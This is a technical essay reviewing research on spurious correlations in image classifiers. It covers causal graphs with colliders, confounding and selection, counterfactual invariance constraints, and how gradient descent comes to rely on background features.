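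Zhang and colleagues' method also has to estimate the style S from the image X. It computes a mean from the network's representation of X and models the style as that mean plus Gaussian noise. Once X is fixed, only the noise varies, and it is independent of the label Y. The estimate therefore can't reproduce the association between Y and the true style, given X, that the graph describes.

Qiao and colleagues keep the assumption that C and S are independent and train an auxiliary classifier to predict the label from their estimate of S. If the assumption held and the estimate contained only S, this classifier could do no better than chance. If it does better, either content has leaked into the estimate or C and S are correlated in the training pictures.

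Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) as consistent with their view. Ilyas and colleagues picked a random target class for each training image, changed the pixels very slightly so that a standard network assigned the image to that class, and relabelled the image to match. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

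Zhang and colleagues take this to show that a network can succeed without the genuine content. But Ilyas and colleagues explain the result by features that are *useful*, which they define as correlated with the true label over the whole distribution of natural images:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A feature that reflects only S can't meet this definition if S and Y are independent. So if the graph is right, the features the new network learned must carry some information about C, even though people can't see it. If they carry information only about S, the independence assumption is wrong. Neither possibility supports the claim that the collider explains why a network does well.

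A feature could also mix the two factors, as the single pixel does. Ilyas and colleagues discuss a similar feature, which combines a useful, robust part with a fragile part that doesn't predict anything by itself in natural images. An attacker could flip such a feature through its fragile part, but a network trained on the relabelled images would then learn that part and fail the test. They conclude that such features can't explain their results.

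Some visible content may have leaked through the relabelling, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a later analysis by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. A variant of the experiment guards against this by using a fixed rule to give every image of one class the same wrong label. Relying on visible features would then consistently lead to the wrong answer, yet the network still scored 43.7%.

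Features that people can't see may well be part of the object. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small, highly predictive pieces of ordinary features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. These pieces belong to C on any sensible division. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the fragile features are, but carrying less information about the label doesn't make a feature part of the background.

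### Ambiguous pictures and compressed ones

A defender of the collider account could object that the two-camera example is free of the ambiguity found in real images. In *Object perception as Bayesian inference*, a review of research on human vision, Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004) stress that projection, occlusion, clutter and lighting make an object's features ambiguous. For instance, a ball's width in a photograph depends on both its size and its distance. A marble near the lens and a football across a field can look equally wide, and learning the distance settles which it is. The review has a section on "perceptual explaining away", so the idea is well established for human vision.

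The last layers of a classifier work with a representation R = r(X), which keeps only part of the image. R is an effect of X, so holding R fixed also opens the path. C may be uncertain given R even when it is clear from the image. The argument about estimates no longer applies, because another part of the network can estimate S from information that R left out. In the example of the camera with two pixels, one unit of the network might compute their sum, R = C + S. R alone gives 75% accuracy. Adding a second unit that gets S from the ground pixel raises this to 100%, since C = R − S.

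This makes background information useful to a real network even when the background and the label are independent. Statisticians call a variable that helps in this way a *suppressor*. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a simple case in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. One measurement contains the signal plus a disturbance, and another contains only the disturbance. On its own, the second measurement predicts the label no better than chance, but subtracting it from the first recovers the label perfectly.

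In a more realistic version, the noise in the two measurements is only partly correlated. With the noise variances that Wilming and colleagues plot (0.8 and 0.5) and a correlation of 0.8, the first measurement alone allows 87% accuracy and the two together allow 97%. The best classifier gives them weights of almost equal size and opposite sign, so it relies heavily on the second measurement even though that measurement has no association with the label. Most of the explanation methods that Wilming and colleagues studied assign importance to it.

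Daylight could play this role in a photograph. The brightness of the ground indicates how strong the sun is, which helps to distinguish a pale animal from a dark one in strong sun. This is the opposite of a shortcut, because a classifier that subtracts one brightness from the other would make the same prediction if the sun had been stronger and both the animal and the ground had been brighter. But pasting a brighter ground under the same animal would change the prediction, so a test that swaps backgrounds would count this classifier as dependent on the background, although the background helps it classify the animal more accurately. Puli and colleagues make the related argument that a classifier can lose accuracy if it is not allowed to vary with the nuisance at all.

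Mixed features can still lower a classifier's accuracy on new data. One of Puli and colleagues' examples has a label y of 0 or 1, a nuisance z, and two measurements. The first is y − z plus noise with a variance of 9, and the second is y + z plus noise with a variance of 0.01. In the training data, z is independent of y and has a variance of 1. The best classifier then relies mostly on the more precise second measurement and is right about 72% of the time. Knowing z as well would raise that to almost 100%, which is another instance of the collider effect. If z instead averages −0.9 when y is 1 and 0.9 when y is 0 in new data, the same classifier is right only about 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Adding the two measurements cancels z, and a classifier that uses only this sum is right about 63% of the time in both settings.

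At most, the collider account shows that a classifier can become vulnerable to a change in the relation between S and Y even when its training data contained no such relation. This supports part of what Zhang and colleagues say. But the classifier reached 72% accuracy because of what y contributed to the measurements, and without that contribution it would have been at chance. The failure also requires new data in which S and Y are correlated, and such data no longer fit the graph.

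It is hard to say how much of this happens in networks trained on photographs. The examples above have two measurements, while Puli and colleagues' own experiments with birds and chest X-rays use training sets in which the nuisance matches the label 90% of the time, so the collider isn't the only path between them. Their definition suggests a test. Researchers could take pictures in which the background is independent of the label, and check whether a predictor given the network's representation predicts the label better when it is also given the true background. A clear improvement would show that the representation mixes information about the background and the label.

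### Other colliders

Several papers on image classifiers discuss colliders, but the collider they mean is not the image. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (Darlow, Jastrzębski and Storkey, 2020) draws a graph much like this one, in which a causal and a non-causal factor both shape the image. It adds a variable for whether a picture enters the dataset, and attributes the correlation between the factors to fixing this variable. For example, people photograph dogs on walks and cats on sofas, although both animals go indoors and out. In *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) and *Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (2024), the collider is the environment that the data come from. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) rules out a collider as the source of the correlations it measures between nuisances and labels, and infers a confounder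 instead. All of these variables can correlate C with S before a particular image is known, so a classifier that uses only the background can beat chance.

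## Where do the strong correlations in real image datasets come from?

A classifier that uses only the background can beat chance only if the background correlates with the label in the data. Researchers mostly attribute this correlation to one of two mechanisms. In confounding, a common cause influences both the background and the label. In selection, the people who assemble a dataset keep some combinations of object and background more often than others. The two mechanisms can produce identical data and still call for different training methods.

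### Measuring the correlation in ImageNet

ImageNet photographs aren't labelled with their background or viewpoint, so we can't count how often each background occurs with each class. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao and colleagues work around this problem using BigGAN, a network that turns a class label and a vector of random numbers into a realistic picture. Moving the vector in certain directions rotates the object, changes its size or alters the background, and a given direction has much the same effect in every class.

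They first generate pictures and shift them by known amounts in these directions. They then train a network to recover the shift from the picture, and run it on real photographs to estimate each one's nuisance values. Finally, they train a small classifier to predict the label from those values alone. If the nuisances were unrelated to the labels, this classifier would do no better than chance. On ImageNet's validation images, its accuracy was up to eight times chance.

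A multiple of chance is hard to interpret without the number of classes, which ranged from 10 to 1,000 in this experiment. Eight times chance would be 80% accuracy with ten classes but 0.8% with 1,000. After removing the object, Bersch and colleagues found an accuracy of 13.3%, which is 133 times chance, although inpainting may have raised it.

Mao and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, because the generator may capture only some of the nuisances. But the estimate is a lower bound only if the estimated values contain no information about the object itself. The network that produces them receives the whole picture, and its errors may differ between bananas and balls, for example. The small classifier could then recognise the object from those errors. One could test this on ObjectNet, because its photographers used randomly assigned rooms, viewpoints and rotations. If estimates of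 those three nuisances still predicted the class there, they would have to contain information about the object.

### A common cause

Mao and colleagues infer a confounder by elimination. A hand in the picture doesn't make something a ladle, so the nuisances don't cause the label. They also take it that no collider is involved. If nuisances and labels are correlated all the same, something must cause both. With U for this confounder, C for whatever generates the object's features and S for the nuisances, their model is

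$$S := f_S(U),\quad X := f_X(C, S, N_X),\quad Y := f_Y(X, U, N_Y)$$

The arrows are U → S, U → Y, S → X ← C and X → Y.

This elimination leaves out two possibilities. One is selection, which is hard to dismiss because people chose which pictures to put online and the makers of ImageNet then chose which of those to include. The other is that the object influences its surroundings. Mao and colleagues see no causal relation between ladles and the hands that often hold them. But to photograph a ladle in use, someone has to hold it, so the ladle is part of the reason the hand is there. An arrow from C to S would explain this correlation without any confounder.

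In this graph, U points to Y and not to C, so the confounder affects the label without affecting the object. C and S remain independent because a collider blocks both paths between them, C → X ← S and C → X → Y ← U → S. This graph would fit a dataset labelled by two teams, where the team that handles farm pictures calls every large animal a cow. Correctly labelled pictures of cows on grass require an arrow from U to C, because the kind of country influences which animal is present and the animal determines the label. The earlier model, where grass raised the probability of a cow from 50% to 82%, has this arrow.

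If the label Y depends only on the object C and some independent noise, any correlation between S and Y implies one between S and C. If S were independent of both C and the noise, it would also be independent of Y. So if the correlation measured in ImageNet is genuine and its annotators labelled the objects, Zhang and colleagues' assumption that C and S are independent is false for ImageNet.

### Selection as a second collider

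Whether a picture enters a dataset can depend on both the object (C) and the scenery (S). Let K be 1 if the dataset includes the picture and 0 if it doesn't. The arrows C → K ← S make K a collider, and K is 1 for every picture in the dataset. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) describes the selection variable as "always conditioned on".

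Suppose C is a fair bit that is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and S is an independent fair bit that is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. An editor who likes typical pictures keeps a photograph with probability 0.9 if the two bits are equal and 0.1 if they differ. The expected numbers out of 1,000 photographs are as follows.

| Animal | Ground | Taken | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| cow | grass | 250 | 225 |
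| cow | sand | 250 | 25 |
| camel | grass | 250 | 25 |
| camel | sand | 250 | 225 |

In the kept data, the ground matches the animal in 450 of 500 pictures, so

$$P(C=S\mid K=1)=\frac{0.5\times 0.9}{0.5\times 0.9+0.5\times 0.1}=0.9$$

The rule "grass means cow" is right 90% of the time among the pictures kept for the dataset and 50% of the time among all the photographs taken. The dataset still has 250 cows and 250 camels, and grass and sand are equally common, so checking the balance of classes and backgrounds separately would not reveal the correlation.

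The image is also a collider, but conditioning on it helps only someone who has the picture and then learns the true ground. K has the same value for every picture in the dataset, so a classifier trained on the dataset can benefit from the ground without using any other part of the image.

An editor can create such a correlation without looking at the background. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the example of a collection of film reviews limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do, genre and rating are correlated in the collection even if they are unrelated among films in general.

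### The same data from a confounder

A confounder can produce the same proportions. Let U be a fair coin, and let C and S each match it with probability 0.947, independently of each other. C and S then match each other with probability 0.947² + 0.053², which is about 0.9, and each is still a fair bit. Confounding and selection both break the assumption that C and S are independent, and in these two examples they produce equally strong correlations.

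How well a classifier works outside the dataset depends on what caused the correlation. If the editor caused it, keeping every photograph would remove it, and a classifier that relies on grass would drop to 50% accuracy on unselected pictures. A correlation caused by the landscape would remain, so the same classifier would be right 90% of the time on new pictures from the same places. It would fail if the link changed, for example because farmers began to keep cows in dry country.

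Schölkopf and colleagues note that learning causal relations often requires data from several environments or the ability to intervene. Kaur and colleagues give a procedure that uses several environments, which they call domains, such as different hospitals, to distinguish confounding, selection, and a third mechanism in which the label causes the spurious factor. Their example of the third is Waterbirds, a dataset whose makers pasted pictures of birds onto new backgrounds chosen according to the label, so Y → S. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

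Let D be the domain. If Y is independent of D given S, the procedure indicates selection. If not, but X is independent of D given S and Y, it indicates that the label causes S. Otherwise it indicates confounding. This works only if the dataset records every spurious factor, all the correlated factors arose in the same way, and the domains don't differ in their objects. If the objects do differ, the data can't distinguish the three mechanisms, so someone has to specify which one applies.

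Kaur and colleagues consider this easier than supplying a whole causal graph, since people often know how a dataset came about. But the same account of a dataset's origin can suggest different mechanisms. In one of their examples, a medical dataset, patients lying down were more likely to be ill. They treat the patient's position as confounded with the diagnosis, but if patients were lying down because they were ill, the label causes the position.

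In Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour correlates with class, and researchers have explained the correlation in two ways. Mao and colleagues made a version with two background colours for each digit and write that "the confounder is us, the dataset creator". Kaur and colleagues treat colour in their own version as an effect of the label. The second explanation fits the construction better, because whoever makes such a dataset looks up the class before picking the colour.

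### Does the image cause the label?

Researchers disagree about the direction of the arrow between C and Y, and about other parts of the causal graph. In Mao and colleagues' graph, the image causes the label (X → Y), as when an annotator looks at a picture and types "ladle".

Mao and colleagues want training data in which P(Y | X) equals P(Y | do(X)), the distribution of labels that would result if someone intervened to set the image. This target is sensible if annotators respond to the image (X → Y). But if the label comes from the scene (C → Y), changing the image doesn't change the label, so P(Y | do(X)) is just P(Y), and a classifier that matched it would ignore the image.

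The arrow X → Y also creates a directed path from the background to the label, S → X → Y. Mao and colleagues argue that the background still doesn't cause the label, because a directed path is necessary for a causal effect but doesn't guarantee one. This is reasonable for clear pictures, but the background can influence the label when a picture is blurred, because an annotator may call a brown shape a cow if it is on a pasture.

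The stated reason for omitting a direct arrow from C to Y is that the label is independent of the object's features once the image is known, but the graph doesn't imply this. Conditioning on X opens the path C → X ← S ← U → Y because X is a collider on it. The independence would hold if the image completely determined C, but that depends on the equation for X, not on the arrows.

With no confounder in the graph, reversing the arrow between the content C and the label Y leaves all the independences unchanged. With a confounder U that points at the label, the arrow's direction matters. If the content causes the label, the path is C → Y ← U → S. The label is a collider, so C and S are independent, but dependent given Y. If the label causes the content, the path is C ← Y ← U → S. The label is now the middle of a chain, so C and S are dependent, but independent given Y. Many training methods push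 a network towards one of these two independences, and it needs to be the one that holds in the graph that produced the data.

### What each graph requires of a classifier

Veitch and colleagues start from the property that developers want. Let X(s) be the picture that the same scene would have produced with the spurious factor set to s. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* if

$$f(X(s)) = f(X(s'))$$

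for all values s and s′, except in cases of probability zero. A photograph records only one setting of the ground, so ordinary data don't allow anyone to check this. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences that ordinary data can reveal, provided the dataset records S. An invariant classifier can use only the part of the image that S doesn't affect, here called X⊥. Whether its output correlates with S depends on the paths between X⊥ and S, and their theorem distinguishes three cases.

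**The label causes the image.** Every path that could otherwise be open passes through Y as the middle of a chain or fork, as in X⊥ ← Y ← U → S. Holding Y fixed blocks these paths, so an invariant classifier satisfies f(X) ⊥ S | Y, meaning its output is independent of S among images with the same label.

**The image causes the label, with possible confounding but no selection.** The label Y is a collider on the path X⊥ → Y ← U → S, so it blocks the path when we don't condition on it. An invariant classifier therefore satisfies f(X) ⊥ S, but conditioning on Y would make f(X) and S dependent.

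**The image causes the label, and there may be selection but no confounding.** Selection into the dataset fixes K, which opens the path X⊥ → Y → K ← S. Holding Y fixed closes this path, so the condition is f(X) ⊥ S | Y. This case needs the extra assumption that the rest of the image gives no further information about the label once X⊥ and S are known. Otherwise the ground could influence the label through the image, and fixing Y would open a second path.

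If the image causes the label and both confounding and selection are present, the theorem gives no condition.

In the selected dataset of cows and camels, f(X) ⊥ S is the wrong condition to impose, because it limits accuracy to 60%. A perfect classifier violates it by outputting "cow" for 90% of the pictures with grass and 10% of those with sand. A classifier that satisfies it must output "cow" equally often on both kinds of ground. The most accurate classifier that does so half the time mislabels 40 of every 90 cows on grass and 40 of every 90 camels on sand. Its accuracy is 60%, and no other rate gives a better result. It also depends on the ground far more than the perfect classifier does, since it recognises every cow on sand but only five in nine on grass. The perfect classifier satisfies f(X) ⊥ S | Y, because all pictures of the same animal get the same output.

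To enforce a condition during training, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the difference between the distributions of outputs for different values of S. They tested this on text, using the language model BERT as the classifier. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews to carry a signal correlated with the rating. Reviewers wrote their text to explain the rating, so the label caused the input and the matching penalty was the one conditional on Y. With that penalty, switching the signal changed 1.4% of predicted labels, compared with 2.8% for the best classifier trained with the other penalty. On natural reviews where the label again caused the text, the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives.

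### Testing the wrong constraint on images

Kaur and colleagues derive similar conditions for the causal factor C itself and require the network's internal representation to satisfy them. Their main graph has content causing the label, and an appendix reverses that arrow. Leaving domains aside, the results are:

| How S relates to Y | If C → Y | If Y → C |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | C ⊥ S and C ⊥ S \| Y | C ⊥ S and C ⊥ S \| Y |
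| Y causes S | C ⊥ S \| Y | C ⊥ S \| Y |
| Confounded (U → S, U → Y) | C ⊥ S | C ⊥ S \| Y |
| Selected (S → K ← Y) | C ⊥ S \| Y | C ⊥ S \| Y |

Kaur and colleagues prove that no single constraint of this kind is right for every dataset, which may explain why methods that do well on one benchmark fail on another. In the middle column, for example, the confounded case needs a different constraint from the selected one. But the proof assumes that content causes the label. In the last column, C ⊥ S | Y is right in all four rows, so a developer who takes the label to be the kind of animal that was present wouldn't need to know which mechanism produced the correlation.

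That convenience depends on the confounder affecting the content only through the label. Suppose farmland has dairy cows and dry country has humped zebu. Both are labelled "cow", but breed is part of the content C and correlates with the ground S through the confounder U. Fixing the label Y doesn't block this path, C ← U → S. A classifier that is more confident about dairy cows than about zebu would therefore violate the constraint even if it ignored the ground. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards more information than necessary when a common cause links S to the part of the image that S doesn't affect.

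Kaur and colleagues ran their image experiment on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. They made lighting depend on the category, with a correlation of 0.9 in one training domain and 0.95 in another, and removed the dependence in the test domain. Since the label Y causes the lighting here, the right constraint conditions on Y. It should also condition on the domain D, because different domains contain different toys.

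| Constraint enforced | Accuracy on the new domain |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| C ⊥ S | 72.7% |
| C ⊥ S \| D | 76.2% |
| C ⊥ S \| Y | 79.7% |
| C ⊥ S \| Y, D | 85.4% |

The right constraint is clearly the best, but all three wrong ones also beat ordinary training. Kaur and colleagues describe wrong constraints as harmful, which in this table is true only in comparison with the right constraint. When the penalty has a large weight, wrong constraints can do worse than ordinary training. As Kaur and colleagues raised the weight, accuracy under C ⊥ S | D fell below 40%, while accuracy under the right constraint hardly changed. They tuned the settings used for the table on validation images from the test distribution. A developer without such images could easily choose too large a weight and would get no warning from the training data.

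Conditioning on the domain mattered much less on their version of coloured MNIST, where all domains use the same digits. The constraint C ⊥ S | Y gave 69.7% accuracy, and also conditioning on D gave 70.4%. Random label errors limit accuracy on that dataset to 75%. Ordinary training reached only 30.9%, because the relation between colour and label reverses in the test domain.

The small NORB and MNIST experiments cover only spurious factors that the label causes or that are independent of it. Kaur and colleagues tested confounding and selection on synthetic data with two input numbers and no images. Consistent with their table, the unconditional constraint did better under confounding and the conditional one did better under selection. They built the correlation themselves in all of these experiments, so they knew the right graph. A developer using a dataset like ImageNet would have to guess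 the graph, and would also need a record of each image's background to apply any of these penalties.

### Passing the test without being invariant

Even with the right graph, a classifier can satisfy the condition without being invariant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that counterfactual invariance implies conditional independences like those above, but that no set of independences implies invariance or even limits how often a binary prediction would change.

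One of their proofs uses a model that translates easily into photographs. Suppose half of all pictures are in portrait format and half in landscape, regardless of what they show. A classifier outputs "cow" for grass in landscape format or sand in portrait format, and "camel" otherwise. It outputs "cow" for half the pictures with grass and half those with sand, whichever animal is present, so it satisfies both f(X) ⊥ S and f(X) ⊥ S | Y, but swapping grass and sand reverses every prediction.

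Fawkes and Evans also work out every causal model that could produce a given set of observations when S and the output each have two values. If the output is independent of S, the share of cases in which changing S leaves the output unchanged is limited only by how often each output value occurs. If each occurs half the time, the share can be anything from 0 to 100%. If one occurs 90% of the time, the share is at least 80%, because at most 10% of the outputs can switch in each direction.

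The portrait-and-landscape classifier is right only half the time, but an accurate classifier can have the same fault on a smaller scale. Suppose blur hides the animal in a random 10% of pictures, and the classifier applies the format rule to those and recognises the animal in the rest. Its accuracy is 95%, and changing the ground alters 10% of its predictions. It still satisfies f(X) ⊥ S | Y, and if the animal and the ground are independent, it also satisfies f(X) ⊥ S.

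Measuring accuracy under an intervention does give a limit. The ground doesn't affect the label, so if a prediction changes with the ground, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Therefore

$$P\big(f(X(s))\ne f(X(s'))\big)\ \le\ P\big(f(X(s))\ne Y\big)+P\big(f(X(s'))\ne Y\big)$$

If a classifier is right 95% of the time when every animal is shown on grass, and 95% of the time when every animal is shown on sand, then switching the ground from grass to sand can change at most 10% of its predictions. Measuring these two accuracies requires photographs or edited images in which someone has set the ground, and accuracy on passively collected pictures can't replace them.

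Veitch and colleagues had already noted that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They regard these conditions as the closest available proxy when only observational data exist, and in their text experiments the matching penalty reduced the number of changed predictions. Fawkes and Evans don't dispute that result, but their proofs mean that a low penalty is not enough to show such an improvement, and that each one has to be shown by changing S and looking at the predictions.

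They also show that if all variables are discrete, then for almost all causal models the only counterfactually invariant functions are those whose inputs S doesn't affect. If S affects every input, the only invariant classifier gives the same answer to every picture. Lighting affects practically every pixel, so this result would seem to rule out a useful classifier that is invariant to lighting.

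The result is less discouraging for images than it sounds. It covers only discrete models, whereas a classifier can combine continuous measurements so that a nuisance affecting all of them cancels out, as in Puli and colleagues' example with two measurements. Digital images have discrete pixel values, and rounding would prevent an exact cancellation, but the definition is so strict that a classifier fails it if changing the light alters one prediction in a million.

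## Why does a classifier use the background when the object alone settles the label?

If the animal is clearly visible in every photograph, a classifier has no need of the background. The image then reveals the causal factor C, and C determines the label Y, so

$$P(Y\mid X,S)=P(Y\mid X)=P(Y\mid C)$$

This holds however strongly confounding or selection ties the background to the animal, unless the image leaves C uncertain, as with the one-pixel camera. A classifier that recognised the animal would be right about every training photograph, including the few cows on sand, and would stay right if the correlation reversed. Networks trained on such photographs use the background anyway. The explanation has to come from how networks learn, because the causal graph describes only how the photographs arose.

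### A weak feature and a strong one

Networks learn by *gradient descent*, a long series of small changes to the weights, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With two classes, the usual loss is the logistic loss (also called cross-entropy), ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the *margin*, the classifier's score with its sign chosen to be positive if it favours the right class and negative if it favours the wrong one.

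Take the two-pixel camera again, without noise. The animal pixel is always +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground pixel is +10 for grass and −10 for sand, and it matches the animal in 90% of photographs. The animal is a perfect but weak feature, while the ground is an imperfect but strong one. Let a be the weight on the animal pixel and s ten times the weight on the ground pixel, so that a and s are what the two pixels contribute to the score for a cow on grass. The margin is a + s when the ground matches and a − s when it doesn't, and the average loss is

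$$L = 0.9\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(a+s)}\big)+0.1\,\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(a-s)}\big)$$

Both weights start at zero, where every photograph has the same influence. All of them push the animal's weight up. For the ground, 90% push up and 10% push down, which leaves a net push of 80%, but the pixel is ten times as large. That makes the change in its weight eight times as large as the change in the animal's weight, and the change in its contribution 80 times as large. With a step size of 0.01, training proceeds roughly like this:

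| Steps | Animal (a) | Ground (s) | Margin, cow on grass | Margin, cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 | −1.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 9.8 | 7.6 |

For the first thousand steps or so, the classifier follows the rule "grass means cow" and is right 90% of the time. The misclassified photographs keep a high loss, which eventually raises the animal's weight enough to correct the errors. But the ground's contribution doesn't return to zero. It levels off at s = ½ ln 9, or about 1.1, where the many photographs with a small loss and the few with a larger one push it equally hard in opposite directions. The animal's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the number of steps. After 10,000 steps, the ground contributes about 28% as much as the animal, and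 halving that figure takes until about step 400,000. In the meantime, the classifier can still make mistakes when the animal is faint. At 10,000 steps, a cow on sand whose animal pixel has a fifth of its normal strength gets 0.8 from the animal and −1.1 from the ground, so the classifier predicts "camel".

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, call this a *statistical skew*. For linear classifiers trained with a closely related loss, they prove that the spurious feature's share shrinks only as c/ln t, where t is training time and c grows with the strength of the correlation.

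To isolate the effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They then duplicated the agreeing images until these outnumbered the others ten to one, which changed the proportions without adding new images to fit. Networks trained on this lopsided set were less robust to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced set, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, even the balanced set didn't produce a fully robust network, and Nagarajan and colleagues suspect further causes specific to neural networks.

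### When exceptions are cheap to fit

With only two pixels, enough training would make the ground's share negligible. Real data can differ because of where gradient descent ends up. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the *max-margin* classifier. Among the classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this is the one whose weights have the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

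Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more images requires a larger norm, both for digits and for CIFAR-10. They don't explain this but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images. Suppose that fitting 900 typical photographs from the animal alone requires a norm of 10, and fitting the 100 exceptions, such as cows on sand, requires a norm of 3. An animal-only classifier for all 1,000 then needs a norm of at least 10. A classifier that also uses the ground can fit the typical photographs with a ground feature of ±1 and a weight of 1. On the exceptions this feature contributes −1, so the animal's weights must contribute 2, which doubles their norm from 3 to 6. The total norm is √(6² + 1²), or about 6.1, provided that the weights for the exceptions don't put any typical photograph on the wrong side.

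So the max-margin classifier must use the ground. If the ground's weight is w, the animal has to supply the remaining 1 − w of the margin on the typical photographs, which takes a norm of 10(1 − w). Since the whole classifier has a norm of at most 6.1, w is at least 0.39. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in norms a *geometric skew*. Longer training doesn't remove the reliance on the ground, because the max-margin classifier that training approaches also relies on it.

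A geometric skew can arise even when the visible nuisance has no correlation with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network on pictures of cats and dogs tinted blue or green at random, with 0.1% of them green, and tested it on green pictures alone. Its accuracy fell by about 20 points or more, and checking that tint was independent of the animal would not have revealed the problem. They trace the drop to the difference between the two colour channels, which is a copy of the picture in the blue images and its negative in the green ones. A feature computed from this difference helps with nearly all the training pictures but misleads the network on green ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green.

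Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, show one way that exceptions can come to add little to the training loss, which is that the classifier memorises them. Their main experiment is in effect the example above with 298 pixels of random noise added. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples and tested it on data with the correlation reversed, where the background matched the label in only 10% of cases. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the classifier was right on every training example but on fewer than 40% of test examples. Its test accuracy was about 90% where the background matched the label and about 30% where it didn't.

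The classifier can memorise the exceptions because each has its own random pattern of noise pixels. If the noise weights are a scaled sum of these patterns, each exception's overlap with its own pattern grows in proportion to the number of noise pixels d, while its chance overlap with any other picture's pattern grows only as √d. Lifting the margin of k exceptions from −1 to +1 takes noise weights with a norm of about 2√(k/d). With 100 exceptions and 10,000 noise pixels, that norm is 0.2, and the ground needs a weight of only 0.1. An animal-only classifier needs a norm of 1. Chance overlaps reduce some margins, but the shortcut with memorisation would still have the smaller norm if its weights were four times as large. This solution fails on new cows on sand because their noise patterns were not in the training data.

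Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature if the shortcut is strong enough and d is at least a constant times k ln(3n), where n is the number of training examples. In their experiment, k ln(3n) is about 800 and d is 300, so the theorem applies only if the constant is below about 0.4. The experiment is better treated as separate evidence for the mechanism. It also shows that the failure doesn't require more weights than training examples, as earlier explanations often assumed it did.

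### Making the margins equal

The animal pixel gives every photograph the same margin, while the ground pixel raises some margins and lowers others. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear setting, with fewer features than examples, a classifier that has exactly the same margin on every training example must ignore both the ground and the noise. They therefore propose losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and rise beyond it. One adds a penalty proportional to the squared score.

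They tested four such losses on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which blond hair correlates with gender. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious factor where the classifier does worst. It rose from 70.8% with ordinary training to between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, and from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8% on CelebA. These are averages of only two runs, and the validation images used for tuning had labels for the spurious factor. When tuned without those labels, the new losses still did better, with 74.5–78.7% against 69.1% on Waterbirds and 70.3–76.7% against 57.5% on CelebA.

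Ordinary training is also sensitive to its settings. Changing the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) moved worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep margins from growing and so have an effect similar to that of their losses. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) describes a related effect in coloured digits, where a large update "resets" a network's growing use of colour, presumably after the network misclassifies digits with the unusual colour.

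Controlling the margin doesn't remove every cause, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks on data that form clusters, such as cows on grass and cows on sand. Larger clusters dominate learning, and they keep more influence after training even with a squared-error loss, which already penalises margins that are too large. If the cluster averages are at right angles to each other and have length 1, the final weight on the direction of a cluster with share π of the data is

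$$w=\frac{\pi}{\sigma^2+\pi}$$

where σ² is the average variance within clusters. With a variance of 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 5% gets 0.17. With no variance, both get 1. This is compatible with the proof about equal margins, which needs an animal feature that takes exactly the same value for every cow. Real cows vary, so exactly equal margins are usually out of reach for a simple classifier.

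### Nonlinear networks

In photographs, the animal's shape is also harder to compute than the colour of the ground. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) defines a feature's *availability* as how easily a network can use it, and finds that a network can rely on an available feature instead of a more predictive one.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, trace this process as a small nonlinear network trains. The label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, so neither input is informative alone. A third input matches the label in most examples, which are the typical ones, and fails to match it in the exceptions. They prove that the network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. Once the typical examples have large margins, their influence on training fades and learning slows while the true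 rule is still suppressed. Accuracy tends to 100% on typical examples and to 0% on exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the shortcut.

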